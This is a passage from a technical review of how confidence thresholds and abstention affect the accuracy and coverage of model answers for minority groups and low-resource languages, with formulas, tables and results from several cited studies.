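Real margins are seldom symmetric, and a further proposition covers skewed ones. If withholding answers helps when margins are symmetric, it still helps when they skew towards confident right answers. Any harm likewise persists when they skew towards confident errors.

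*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, gives a more general condition that does not depend on a particular shape of distribution. If less confident answers are never more accurate on average than more confident ones, raising the threshold cannot increase selective error. Like a good AUROC, this condition protects a group only if it holds within that group.

The same problem can occur when models predict a number, such as a price, instead of choosing a label. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) studies models that abstain when they expect a large error, and shows that predictions for a minority can get worse as the models abstain more often. The paper proves that this cannot happen if the model's internal representation of the input captures everything that group membership would reveal about the outcome. It also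 cannot happen if the model correctly estimates both the average outcome and its spread for each group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) instead attributes the falling accuracy that Jones and colleagues found to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Concentrated uncertainty explains why these groups get fewer answers, but the answers they do get become less accurate because of confident errors. The blond men in CelebA, for example, would have been better off if the classifier had been less certain about them.

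### A fairer comparison

We might expect a group that starts with lower accuracy to finish with lower accuracy, even if the threshold is applied equally to everyone. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference. The reference releases the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but selects them at random, regardless of group. All groups therefore keep the same fraction of their right answers, and all keep the same fraction of their wrong ones.

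If the minority with a mean of +0.25 makes up a tenth of users, the threshold of 1 keeps 58% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones across all users. If the minority's answers were kept at those rates, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 84%, with 41% coverage. In fact, the threshold raises its accuracy to only 68%, with 33% coverage. Most of the group's shortfall after abstention therefore comes from how the threshold sorts its answers, and the rest comes from its lower starting accuracy.

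The trained classifiers also did worse than the reference on their worst groups. Another result, Proposition 3, explains why the reference is so hard to match. Consider a threshold only just above zero. It removes answers whose margins are very close to 0, and about half of those are right and half wrong, in every group. To match the reference, the worst group has to lose at least as large a fraction of its errors as other users do. But it has more errors to begin with, so it needs more answers near zero. For a worst group that starts above 50%, matching the reference at every threshold requires

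$$\frac{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}{f_{\text{others}}(0)} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{error rate of the worst group}}{\text{error rate of the others}},$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero, or roughly how many of its answers are close calls. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example, the minority's error rate is 2.5 times the majority's, while its density at zero is only 1.6 times as high. The condition fails, as it must, since the minority ended below the reference.

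So the worst group can keep up only if the model has low confidence in its answers for that group much more often, in proportion to how much more often those answers are wrong. The findings on obscure facts suggest that models are unlikely to meet this condition, because confidence fell by less than accuracy did. Jones and colleagues also proved that the worst group cannot beat the reference at any threshold if the groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift.

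### Training for equal accuracy first

Abstention worked much better on classifiers that Jones and colleagues had trained differently. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how bad the model's errors are, over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy in every group at full coverage. When they then abstained, accuracy rose in every group, including the worst.

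The training shifts the worst group's margin distribution to the right until it resembles the others. Groups with equal accuracy can still receive unequal service when the model abstains. Suppose one group has margins with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without abstention, the model is 84% accurate on both. At a threshold of 1, it answers 52% of the first group's questions with 96% accuracy, but only 16% of the second group's with 99% accuracy.

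Group DRO requires someone to label the training examples by group. These labels are easy to supply when the groups are languages or states. Examples are harder to get in a region with sparse data, and group DRO can only give more weight to existing ones.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) complicates the case for robust training. It studies conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels large enough to contain the right one at a stated rate. The study set that rate at 90% and applied one threshold to all groups. In one test on Waterbirds, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. The paper attributes both this shortfall and the disparities that Jones and colleagues found to applying a single threshold to two different score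 distributions.

With one image model, a form of robust training that retrains the final layer on group-balanced data raised the worst group's coverage to 85%, meaning that the predicted set of labels included the correct one 85% of the time. Keeping the ordinary model and giving each group its own threshold achieved the same coverage. Both methods need examples sorted by group. Coverage shows little about how well either method serves users who want a single answer, because when there are only two possible labels, a set containing both is always correct but uninformative.

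### Replications and counterexamples

The closest study to a replication uses models that match images to text descriptions and were not trained on these datasets. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three such models on Waterbirds, each with two wordings of the labels. It measured confidence as the gap between a model's scores for its top two labels. With a threshold meant to answer 80% of images, the worst group did worse than the group-agnostic reference in five of the six cases. In one of these, its selective error was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. Changing only the background behind a bird changed the confidence, so the misleading cue affected the decision to abstain as well as the choice of label.

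Sahoo and colleagues then replaced the gap with the model's score for its top label alone. On Waterbirds, this removed the excess over the reference and made coverage much more even. The least-answered group went from 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage to only 4 to 6 points below. But the overall error rate rose by about two points, and the worst group's error rate did not clearly change.

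NICO++, another image dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, is a counterexample. The worst group was not clearly behind the reference with either score, and using the top score alone raised that group's error rate by 5 to 7 points. For one model, switching to the top score was no better than mixing random noise into the original confidence, which evens out coverage by making the threshold less selective. An evaluator who checks only whether coverage has become more equal could mistake noise for a fairer score.

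Average error rates can hide large differences in how well language models moderate harmful and harmless content. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), small open models decide whether to flag posts, prompts and replies as unsafe. Withholding the least confident decisions lowered every model's overall error rate. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful items but wrongly flagged 85% of harmless ones. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so it assigned very high confidence to its false alarms. Its accuracy on harmless items was 15%, far below the 50% line. If its margins are roughly symmetric, a stricter threshold would make its released decisions on harmless items even less accurate while lowering its overall error rate.

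Hate speech often mentions protected groups, so classifiers learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse and penalise neutral or anti-racist comments, according to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026). Sending low-confidence cases to a human reviewer does not help the people who wrote those comments if the classifier assigns those errors high confidence.

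A change in the mix of users causes a related failure. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a single threshold for each of several small language models to keep the error rate among answered questions within a fixed limit. When the mix of groups in the test questions differed moderately from the mix used to set the threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. A developer who tunes a chatbot on mostly mainstream questions and then deploys it in a regional advice service would face this kind of shift.

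### Accuracy bought by leaving people out

Commercial chatbots usually decide for themselves when to decline, and selective refusals can also make them look more accurate. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked models to infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names, as social scientists sometimes do, and compared the results with the voters' own reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 50.5% of the voters and got 89.3% of those right. A conventional classifier that labels everyone got 90.0% of the same voters right, and 94.1% of the half on which it was most confident. Haiku's accuracy therefore depended heavily on which names it labelled.

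Haiku left out half the voters, and its "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters. This helped inflate the estimated age gap between White and Black voters, which was 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years. Some of the missing labels were refusals to classify race rather than signs of doubt, so the result reflects Haiku's safety training as well as its confidence.

Pipal and colleagues also tested how well models infer gender from Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Conventional tools have little training data for these names and do worst on women. When Haiku labelled a name female, it was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a widely used commercial tool. But it recognised only 10.4% of the mostly female names, while the commercial tool recognised 61.6%. Haiku therefore serves this group far worse when measured by the number of women it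 correctly identifies, despite its much lower selective error.

This result is expected when a model has little information about a group and its confidence reflects that. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to confidence thresholds because they penalise subgroups for being small.

### Spurious correlation is not the same as sparse data

Jones and colleagues studied image and text classifiers from around 2020, most of which chose between two labels, on datasets with a misleading cue. Asking a chatbot about local law differs from these classification tasks in ways that affect which of the study's results apply.

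The 50% line applies to two-way choices. A classifier that knows nothing and chooses between two labels is right about half the time, so it has to be misled to do worse. A chatbot guessing a notice period or naming a disease has more options, so ignorance alone can put its accuracy well below 50%. A confidence threshold will still help if the chatbot's confidence in those guesses is low, and higher for the right ones. The ranking of answers by confidence within the group matters, as it does in the two-way case, but the group's starting accuracy no longer predicts how good that ranking is.

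Jones and colleagues defined their groups partly by the right answer. Nobody can tell in advance that a photograph belongs to the group "blond men", because the classifier has to decide whether the man is blond. A language or a jurisdiction can be known before the model answers, which makes protection easier in principle. If a model's confidence is calibrated within Swahili, the accuracy of the Swahili answers it releases equals their average confidence, which can only rise as the threshold rises. Swahili speakers might get far fewer answers, but the ones they did get would be more accurate. The NICO++ result also supports this, because its groups are settings, such as the surroundings of an object, and do not depend on the right label. However, the two image datasets differ in too many other respects for the comparison to be conclusive.

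Patients with rare diseases are more like the blond men in CelebA. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with the same findings have a common disease and the other five have an ultra-rare one. A perfectly calibrated system diagnoses the common disease in all 100 with 95% confidence, and it is wrong about those five. With any threshold below 95%, the system still gives the five their wrong diagnosis, while it declines to answer for more typical patients whose diagnoses are less certain. Calibration across everyone with the same findings does not protect the five, and a doctor cannot ask for a stricter threshold for them without already suspecting the rare disease.

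A model's confidence can rank wrong answers above right ones. Jiang and colleagues found that, for one language model with 32 billion parameters, the AUROC of token-probability confidence fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones. Among patients with ultra-rare diseases, the model's wrong diagnoses were more likely than its right ones to clear a confidence threshold.

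## Can confidence tell right answers from wrong ones in minority languages?

In an early study, *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) trained two multilingual models, both older than today's chatbots, on English examples of four tasks and then tested them in other languages. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the expected calibration error of one model, XLM-R, was 7.3% in English and 19.1% in Swahili. Calibration was worse in languages with less text in the model's original training data, but also in languages whose grammar is less like that of English, so the study does not show how much of the problem comes from sparse data alone.

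*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in eight families of newer open models. On exam questions in 15 languages, every family's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.16 lower outside English. On a reading test in 122 languages, Llama 3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more text on the web. But the models were also less accurate outside English, so the lower AUROC could mean either that their confidence is less informative in those languages or that it is equally uninformative about hard questions in every language.

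### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly tried to separate these explanations in 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Ewe and Wolof. It used five multiple-choice benchmarks and ten open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most results come from seven of the models on AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option exam questions professionally translated from English. Three more models, built for African languages, did no better than chance even in English, so Grimbly could not assess their confidence.

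| AfriMMLU, average of seven models | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 35% |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, verbalised confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ECE, token probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| ECE, verbalised confidence | 0.23 | 0.56 |

In the African languages, verbalised confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance. Self-consistency performed much like token probability, and increasing the number of samples from 10 to 40 raised its AUROC in these languages by at most 0.024 in the three models Grimbly tested.

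Verbalised confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English. The extra calibration error appeared in six of the seven models, even when the model gave the same answer to both prompts. It almost disappeared on AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that stated percentages had the worst calibration of the methods they tested, averaged over seven well-resourced languages including English. Verbalised confidence can therefore be the poorer signal even where training data are plentiful.

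### Weaker confidence or harder questions?

An AfriMMLU question has the same content in every language, but it can be much harder for a model to answer in Yoruba than in English. This difference in difficulty could produce the whole gap in AUROC. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. To get 69% of the questions right in English, it has to know 59% of the answers. To get 35% right in the African languages, it has to know only 13%, and about 62% of its right answers are lucky guesses. No confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Even if confidence separated knowledge from guesswork perfectly, AUROC would be 0.93 in English and 0.69 in the African languages, a gap about as large as the one observed.

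Real models also learn falsehoods, so Grimbly made several direct comparisons between the languages. These required a measure of how hard each English question is, and Grimbly used the error rate of 5,226 other open models.

| Comparison (token probability) | African minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| All African questions against only the hardest English ones | +0.015 |
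| Those same hardest questions in both languages | −0.046 |
| Questions of equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

For the second row, Grimbly added English questions, starting with the hardest, until the models were as accurate in English as in the African languages. The gap nearly vanished, because confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones poorly on hard English questions, with an AUROC of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English across all questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models had answered many of those confidently and wrongly.

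For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups of similar difficulty in English, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained across two measures of difficulty and three ways of weighting the groups.

Each method has a flaw that biases the result towards its own conclusion. Matching accuracy compares ordinary African-language questions with English questions chosen because models do badly on them, which can hide a weakness in African-language confidence. Matching English difficulty does not make the questions equally hard for the model in both sets of languages. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was still 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages, and a question's accuracy in English correlated only weakly (0.35) with its accuracy in those languages.

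Settling the dispute would require questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, with accuracy far enough above chance that confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. AfriMMLU contains almost no such questions. Where the two accuracies were close, both were near chance, and confidence was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones in both languages.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that reflects only how hard a question is and ignores the answer. Its calibration was almost perfect and its AUROC was 0.83, about the same as Grimbly's English figure of 0.82. English confidence could therefore owe much of its AUROC to telling easy questions from hard ones. The study concerns variations in wording within English, not different languages.

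That ability is still useful to English speakers, who ask many questions that the model finds easy, but it protects Yoruba speakers much less because they ask few such questions. More of the answers in Yoruba are wrong and confidence does little to show which ones, whether because confidence is a weaker signal in Yoruba or because the questions are harder for the model.

### The cost in unanswered questions

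To measure what this costs users, Grimbly defined coverage-to-match-risk, the largest share of questions that a model can answer in a language without exceeding its English error rate:

$$\text{C2MR}(\ell) = \max\{\kappa : r_\ell(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}.$$

Here $r_\ell(\kappa)$ is the selective error in language $\ell$ when the model answers only the share $\kappa$ of questions on which it is most confident, and $r_{\text{English}}$ is its error rate when it answers every English question. A value of 100% would mean the model can safely answer as much in that language as in English.

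When held to their English error rate of 31%, which is not a strict standard, the seven models answered an average of 7.6% of the African-language questions (95% interval, 5.1% to 10.4%). Out of 1,000 such questions, a typical model would answer 76, get about 53 of those right, and withhold about 300 other right answers.

Ranking the same answers perfectly would raise coverage to its ceiling of 50.8%, but it would require picking out the lucky guesses, which no confidence score can do. In the simple example above, a score that perfectly separated knowledge from guesswork would allow about 23% coverage. Better confidence scores could help considerably, but most of the missing coverage would require more accurate models in these languages.

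Swahili had the highest coverage, at about 20%, and most of the languages were below 10%. Coverage followed the models' accuracy in a language more closely than it followed the standard ranking of languages by available resources. In the three models where Grimbly tested it, self-consistency allowed no coverage at the English error rate, even with 40 samples per question. These figures are somewhat inflated because Grimbly chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right, whereas a deployer has to choose it beforehand.

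### Why recalibration leaves coverage unchanged

Recalibration appears to solve the problem if one looks only at ECE. Grimbly used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled examples and replaces each confidence $p$ with

$$g(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b)}}, \qquad a > 0.$$

Grimbly fitted the formula on half of the questions, separately for each model and language, and tested it on the other half. In the African languages, ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. Coverage at the English error rate stayed at 7.5% on the test half.

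Coverage did not change because $g$ is strictly increasing, so recalibration keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a confidence of 0.95, a right answer 0.90 and another wrong answer 0.70, and recalibration turns these into 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.40 after recalibration releases the same two answers as a threshold of 0.90 did before. No threshold, before or after recalibration, releases the right answer without the more confident wrong one. The same argument applies to any strictly increasing formula, and it also explains why AUROC does not change.

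Recalibration still brings confidence closer to actual accuracy. A person who sees 45% instead of 95% has a reason to check the answer, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 will withhold it. But if nearly all recalibrated confidences are low, that system will answer almost nothing. For verbalised confidence in African languages, Platt scaling cut ECE to 0.04, but AUROC stayed near 0.5, so confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as chance. Improving that separation requires new information about each answer, such as signals from a model's intermediate layers.

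### Instruction tuning and confidence

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, is one source of the overconfidence. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three small open models on data in well-resourced languages and tested them on exam questions in 42 languages. After one such run, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose only from 43.1% to 44.0%, while its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.073. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose more, from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.32. In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy did not.

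Tuning does not always harm calibration. On a harder benchmark with up to ten options per question, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy and slightly improved its calibration. The harm also seems partly avoidable. With label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer, Llama's ECE after the same tuning was 0.038 instead of 0.073, with almost no change in accuracy. This required no extra data from low-resource languages.

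Confidence scores can get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones even when their ECE rises. In the seven well-resourced languages that Terranova and colleagues studied, instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probability and self-consistency but improved how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. It also improved the calibration of verbalised confidence. It is unclear whether tuning also improves ranking in minority languages, because the 42-language study measured calibration but not ranking (AUROC).

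### Larger models and translated questions

One might expect larger models to close the gap. In Grimbly's tests they improved in every language, but they improved more in English.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African | AUROC, English | AUROC, African | African coverage at English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 7% |
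| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 33% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 9% |

The last column somewhat understates the progress, because the standard gets stricter as accuracy in English improves. The error rate allowed in African languages is 18% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 31% for the 7B model. AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve across all models and languages, but the larger models moved much further along it in English.

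Translating the African-language questions into English before the model answered them also helped. For the eight models below 32 billion parameters, machine translation raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06, but at equal English difficulty it closed only about a quarter of the gap. Grimbly used a small translation model, which probably introduced errors, so a better one might close more of the gap.

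Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better in models that are already accurate in the language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models of 26 to 57 billion parameters, trained to choose among fixed options and give each a probability. Their accuracy was around 90% in English and about 8 points lower in Tamil on matched questions. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell only from 0.895 to 0.853. Working outside English therefore does not always lead to poor separation.

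Even this small loss of AUROC, together with the lower accuracy, greatly reduced the share of questions the models could answer reliably. If 95% of the released answers had to be correct, the models could answer 85% of the questions in English but only 60% in Tamil, even with a threshold set specifically for Tamil. The loss of accuracy also varied widely by base model. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. For a Tamil service, the choice of base model may matter more than the confidence score.

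Du and colleagues also found that machine-translating a test can make the accuracy gap between English and another language look smaller. On a set of reading questions, the models' accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English when people had translated the questions, but only 6.2 points below when a language model had. Machine-translated text probably stays closer to the English original. A developer who uses machine translation to build a cheap minority-language test may therefore underestimate how much checking the models' confidence needs.

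### Open-ended answers and leading models

Confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests, where it can be read from the probability of an option letter, but most users ask questions without options. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3 on open factual questions and on mathematics problems that required written working. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) on the factual questions was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages. On the mathematics problems it was 14.7% in English and 30.1% in other languages, and it reached 46.7% in Bengali, where Llama 3 solved only 18% of the problems. ECE measures calibration, so these figures do not show how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

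Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence on ranking in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. They asked models of 7 to 70 billion parameters questions with short answers, such as the capital of a county in Texas, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Then they trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether each answer was right. Between English and the lower-resource languages, the models' accuracy often fell several times as much as the classifiers' AUROC. The models' internal activity may therefore contain more information about errors than their reported confidence does.

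A minority-language service would struggle to use these classifiers. They worked poorly when trained only on English examples, so a developer would need labelled answers in the users' own language. The test also covered only a few types of factual question, such as capitals and official languages, and a classifier could do well partly by learning which of those questions are easy. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu have far more speakers, and more text, than Ewe or Wolof.

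There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two of them scored better than a human tester at stating probabilities for multiple-choice answers, but all 200 questions were in English. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on models designed mainly for Arabic, compared how often models abstain on obscure factual questions. Among questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on fewer than 2% in both English and Arabic. The Jais 3 models abstained on 68% to 84% in Arabic and 80% to 94% in English, though they also answered far fewer questions correctly. At low reasoning effort, the Jais 3 models also almost stopped abstaining. The Gemini result may already be out of date, because Google's newer Gemini 4 models guess much less often on AA-Omniscience. Arabic is also not a minority language.

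For much smaller languages, the available evidence concerns ability rather than confidence. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating text through several languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on low-resource African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. If leading models follow the same pattern as Grimbly's smaller ones, their confidence will be least informative in the languages where they make the most errors.

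## Who is served when one confidence threshold applies to every language?

Several companies now sell models that report their confidence. A developer writes a question with a fixed list of options, sends it with a user's message, and gets back a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI introduced the format in September 2026 with a model called Jev, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity had similar products by mid-October. TypeSafe AI suggests acting automatically on confident answers and passing the rest to a person or a larger model. A developer whose users write in many languages can apply one confidence threshold to every language, and Yao and colleagues measured which users this serves.

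### Fifty-one languages, one threshold

The study used 1,000 voice-assistant requests from MASSIVE, a public dataset that has each request in 51 languages. Three interfaces had to classify each request as one of 59 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The question and the options were always in English, and the confidence threshold was 0.9. The researchers fixed the sample, the threshold and the main measure in a written plan before they sent the first request, so they could not later pick a threshold that made the gap look large.

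In one case from this work, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly understood a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese ("heh siri jam pira"). The right answer got a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the system would act only on the English request.

The main measure compares like with like. For each language $L$, take the set $B_L$ of requests that the model got right both in English and in $L$, and let $H(u)$ be 1 if a version of request $u$ clears the threshold and 0 if it does not. The gap is

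$$d_L = \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{u \in B_L}\bigl(H_{\text{English}}(u) - H_L(u)\bigr),$$

and the first row of the table gives its average over the 50 other languages.

| Threshold of 0.9 | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English handled more often, both answers right | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage, English / Swahili / Javanese | 59 / 36 / 27% | 75 / 41 / 47% | 78 / 48 / 55% |
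| Accuracy, English / Swahili / Javanese | 78 / 66 / 64% | 88 / 71 / 70% | 88 / 71 / 73% |
| Highest selective error in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Right but withheld, English / Swahili | 22 / 32% | 16 / 33% | 13 / 24% |

English came out ahead of all 50 other languages on each of three interfaces. On gpt-6-luna, its lead ranged from 2 points over Japanese to 37 over Javanese. In a smaller, earlier study of that interface, average coverage was 17 points lower than English for the 12 languages with the least data and tooling, and 8 points lower for the seven best-resourced languages.

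Few of the answers that cleared the threshold were wrong in any language, so it protected users from wrong answers fairly well on this task. The harm came from withholding correct answers, which happened on 32% of all Swahili requests on gpt-6-luna and about 39% of Javanese ones.

A calibration check on that interface would not have revealed the problem. No language's ECE differed from English's by more than 1.8 points, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. Calibration requires only that confidence match accuracy, so a model can be less accurate in Swahili and still pass if its confidence is lower by the same amount.

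The staff who receive the withheld requests might not notice the problem either. Out of every 1,000 Swahili requests, gpt-6-luna passes on about 640, though it had the right answer to about 320 of them. Out of every 1,000 English requests, it passes on about 410 and had the right answer to about 220. Roughly half of the requests passed on in each language didn't need to be, but the Swahili queue is much longer. Yao and colleagues did not measure how the wait affects users. That depends on whether anyone who reads Swahili is at work. If nobody is, passing the request to a person amounts to refusing it.

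### How much of the gap comes from accuracy?

A model that makes more errors in Swahili should be less confident there, even on its correct answers, because it cannot identify them in advance. Comparing only correct answers across languages therefore doesn't prove that the lower confidence is unjustified.

The researchers first recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers in every language were right, keeping the rates at which each language's right and wrong answers were released. Coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than in the average language. The recalculation removes the direct effect of having fewer right answers to release, but it doesn't correct for the fact that a calibrated model tends to assign lower confidence even to its right answers in a language where it often fails.

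For a deployer, it is more useful to compare languages held to the same safety standard. Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, chosen on a random half of the requests so that no more than 5% of the released answers were wrong. They then applied the threshold to the other half. Averaged over 200 random splits, coverage on gpt-6-luna was 58% in English and 41% on average in the other languages. The corresponding figures were 81% and 63% on Microsoft's interface, and 87% and 68% on Perplexity's. English led by 17.3 to 18.9 points across the three systems. Coverage in Javanese was only about 10% on gpt-6-luna.

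If the model's confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, coverage could have reached accuracy divided by 0.95, and English would have led by only about 4 to 8 points. Most of the lead therefore exists because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in other languages. This may be because the same question is harder for the model in another language, as with the exam questions in African languages.

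*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages such as Javanese, Madurese and Buginese, found a similar pattern for Jev. Its ECE was lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian on two of three test sets, and not clearly different on the third. But on all three, its confident answers contained more errors in the regional languages, averaged over every possible level of coverage. Fadli and colleagues interpret this as poorer ranking of errors, but the measure also gets worse whenever accuracy falls, so it does not isolate ranking.

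Equal coverage does not guarantee better service. An older, smaller classifier trained on examples from the MASSIVE dataset in all 51 languages had a coverage gap of only 1.8 points and handled 91% of English requests. But it got 13.9% of the Khmer requests it handled wrong, the highest error rate of any language. Its coverage was more even partly because it was overconfident in every language, with an expected calibration error of 9 to 14 points.

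### Requests written in African languages

Every non-English request in MASSIVE is a translation from English, so stilted wording could explain some of the gap. To test this, Yao and colleagues used requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, 622 of which came with a human translation into English. The English translations still cleared the threshold more often than the originals, by 25.0 to 33.4 points among requests that the model got right in both versions. On Microsoft's interface, coverage was 33% for the originals and 80% for the English translations.

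Each language contributed 31 to 40 of these requests, too few to rank the languages. But the gap is too large, and too consistent across the three interfaces, for poor translation in MASSIVE to be its main cause.

The researchers also tested whether the English question and options put other languages at a disadvantage. When they machine-translated both into each user's language, the gap changed by less than three points on two interfaces and grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna. Some of the translations were bad; the Swahili version, for instance, used the word for "mark" in place of "alarm". Correcting the Swahili version raised coverage by only about one point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

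### The same threshold on a harder task

Far more errors passed the 0.9 threshold on another task, XNLI. Like AfriXNLI, it is a natural language inference test, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran 300 sentence pairs in 15 languages through gpt-6-luna. The table compares the results with those from 150 MASSIVE requests.

| gpt-6-luna, threshold of 0.9 | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective error | Right but withheld |
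|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, English | 83% | 60% | 1% | about 23% |
| Intent, Urdu | 76% | 46% | 1% | about 31% |
| Inference, English | 82% | 68% | 11% | about 21% |
| Inference, Urdu | 64% | 47% | 29% | about 31% |

The system acted on almost the same share of Urdu inputs in both tasks, but it was wrong on 1 of the 69 requests it handled in the first and on 40 of the 140 sentence pairs it handled in the second. It withheld right answers at about the same rate in both tasks. For Urdu, the threshold therefore withheld too many right answers in both tasks and was safe only in the first.

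On the inference task, confidence did not drop along with accuracy. ECE was 9 points in English and about 20 in Urdu, Swahili and Arabic, so a calibration check would have caught the problem here. A stricter threshold would not have solved it, because no threshold brought the observed error down to 5% in any language, and only English and Bulgarian could reach 10%.

Jev has the same weakness on inference. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran it on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. On AfriXNLI, in English, French and 16 African languages, its accuracy was 64% and its ECE was 16.5 points. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, its ECE was 1.5 points, but that figure pools languages in which accuracy ranges from 97.2% (English) to 37.4% (Nigerian Fulfulde). As the pooling example with a majority and a minority showed, a low average ECE is weak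 evidence that the model's confidence is right in Fulfulde.

### Translation and separate thresholds

The most obvious fixes are to translate each request into English first or to give each language its own threshold. Yao and colleagues tried both on the 1,000 MASSIVE requests.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at 0.9, before → after translation | 11.2 → 0.8 points | 11.7 → 1.0 points | 8.6 → 1.4 points |
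| English's lead at a 5% error target, before → after translation | 17.3 → 13.7 points | 18.0 → 6.7 points | 18.9 → 10.8 points |
| Separate thresholds that missed the 5% target | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| Certified thresholds found with 150 / 300 / 500 labels | 2 / 11 / 18% | 30 / 63 / 87% | 27 / 55 / 78% |

Translating requests into English nearly closed the coverage gap at the 0.9 confidence threshold. With GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, as the translator, Swahili coverage on gpt-6-luna rose from 36% to 58%, one point short of English. The Swahili requests were originally in English, so translating them back might recover the original sentence. This happened with 18.4% of the translations across all languages, but the improvement was about as large without those cases.

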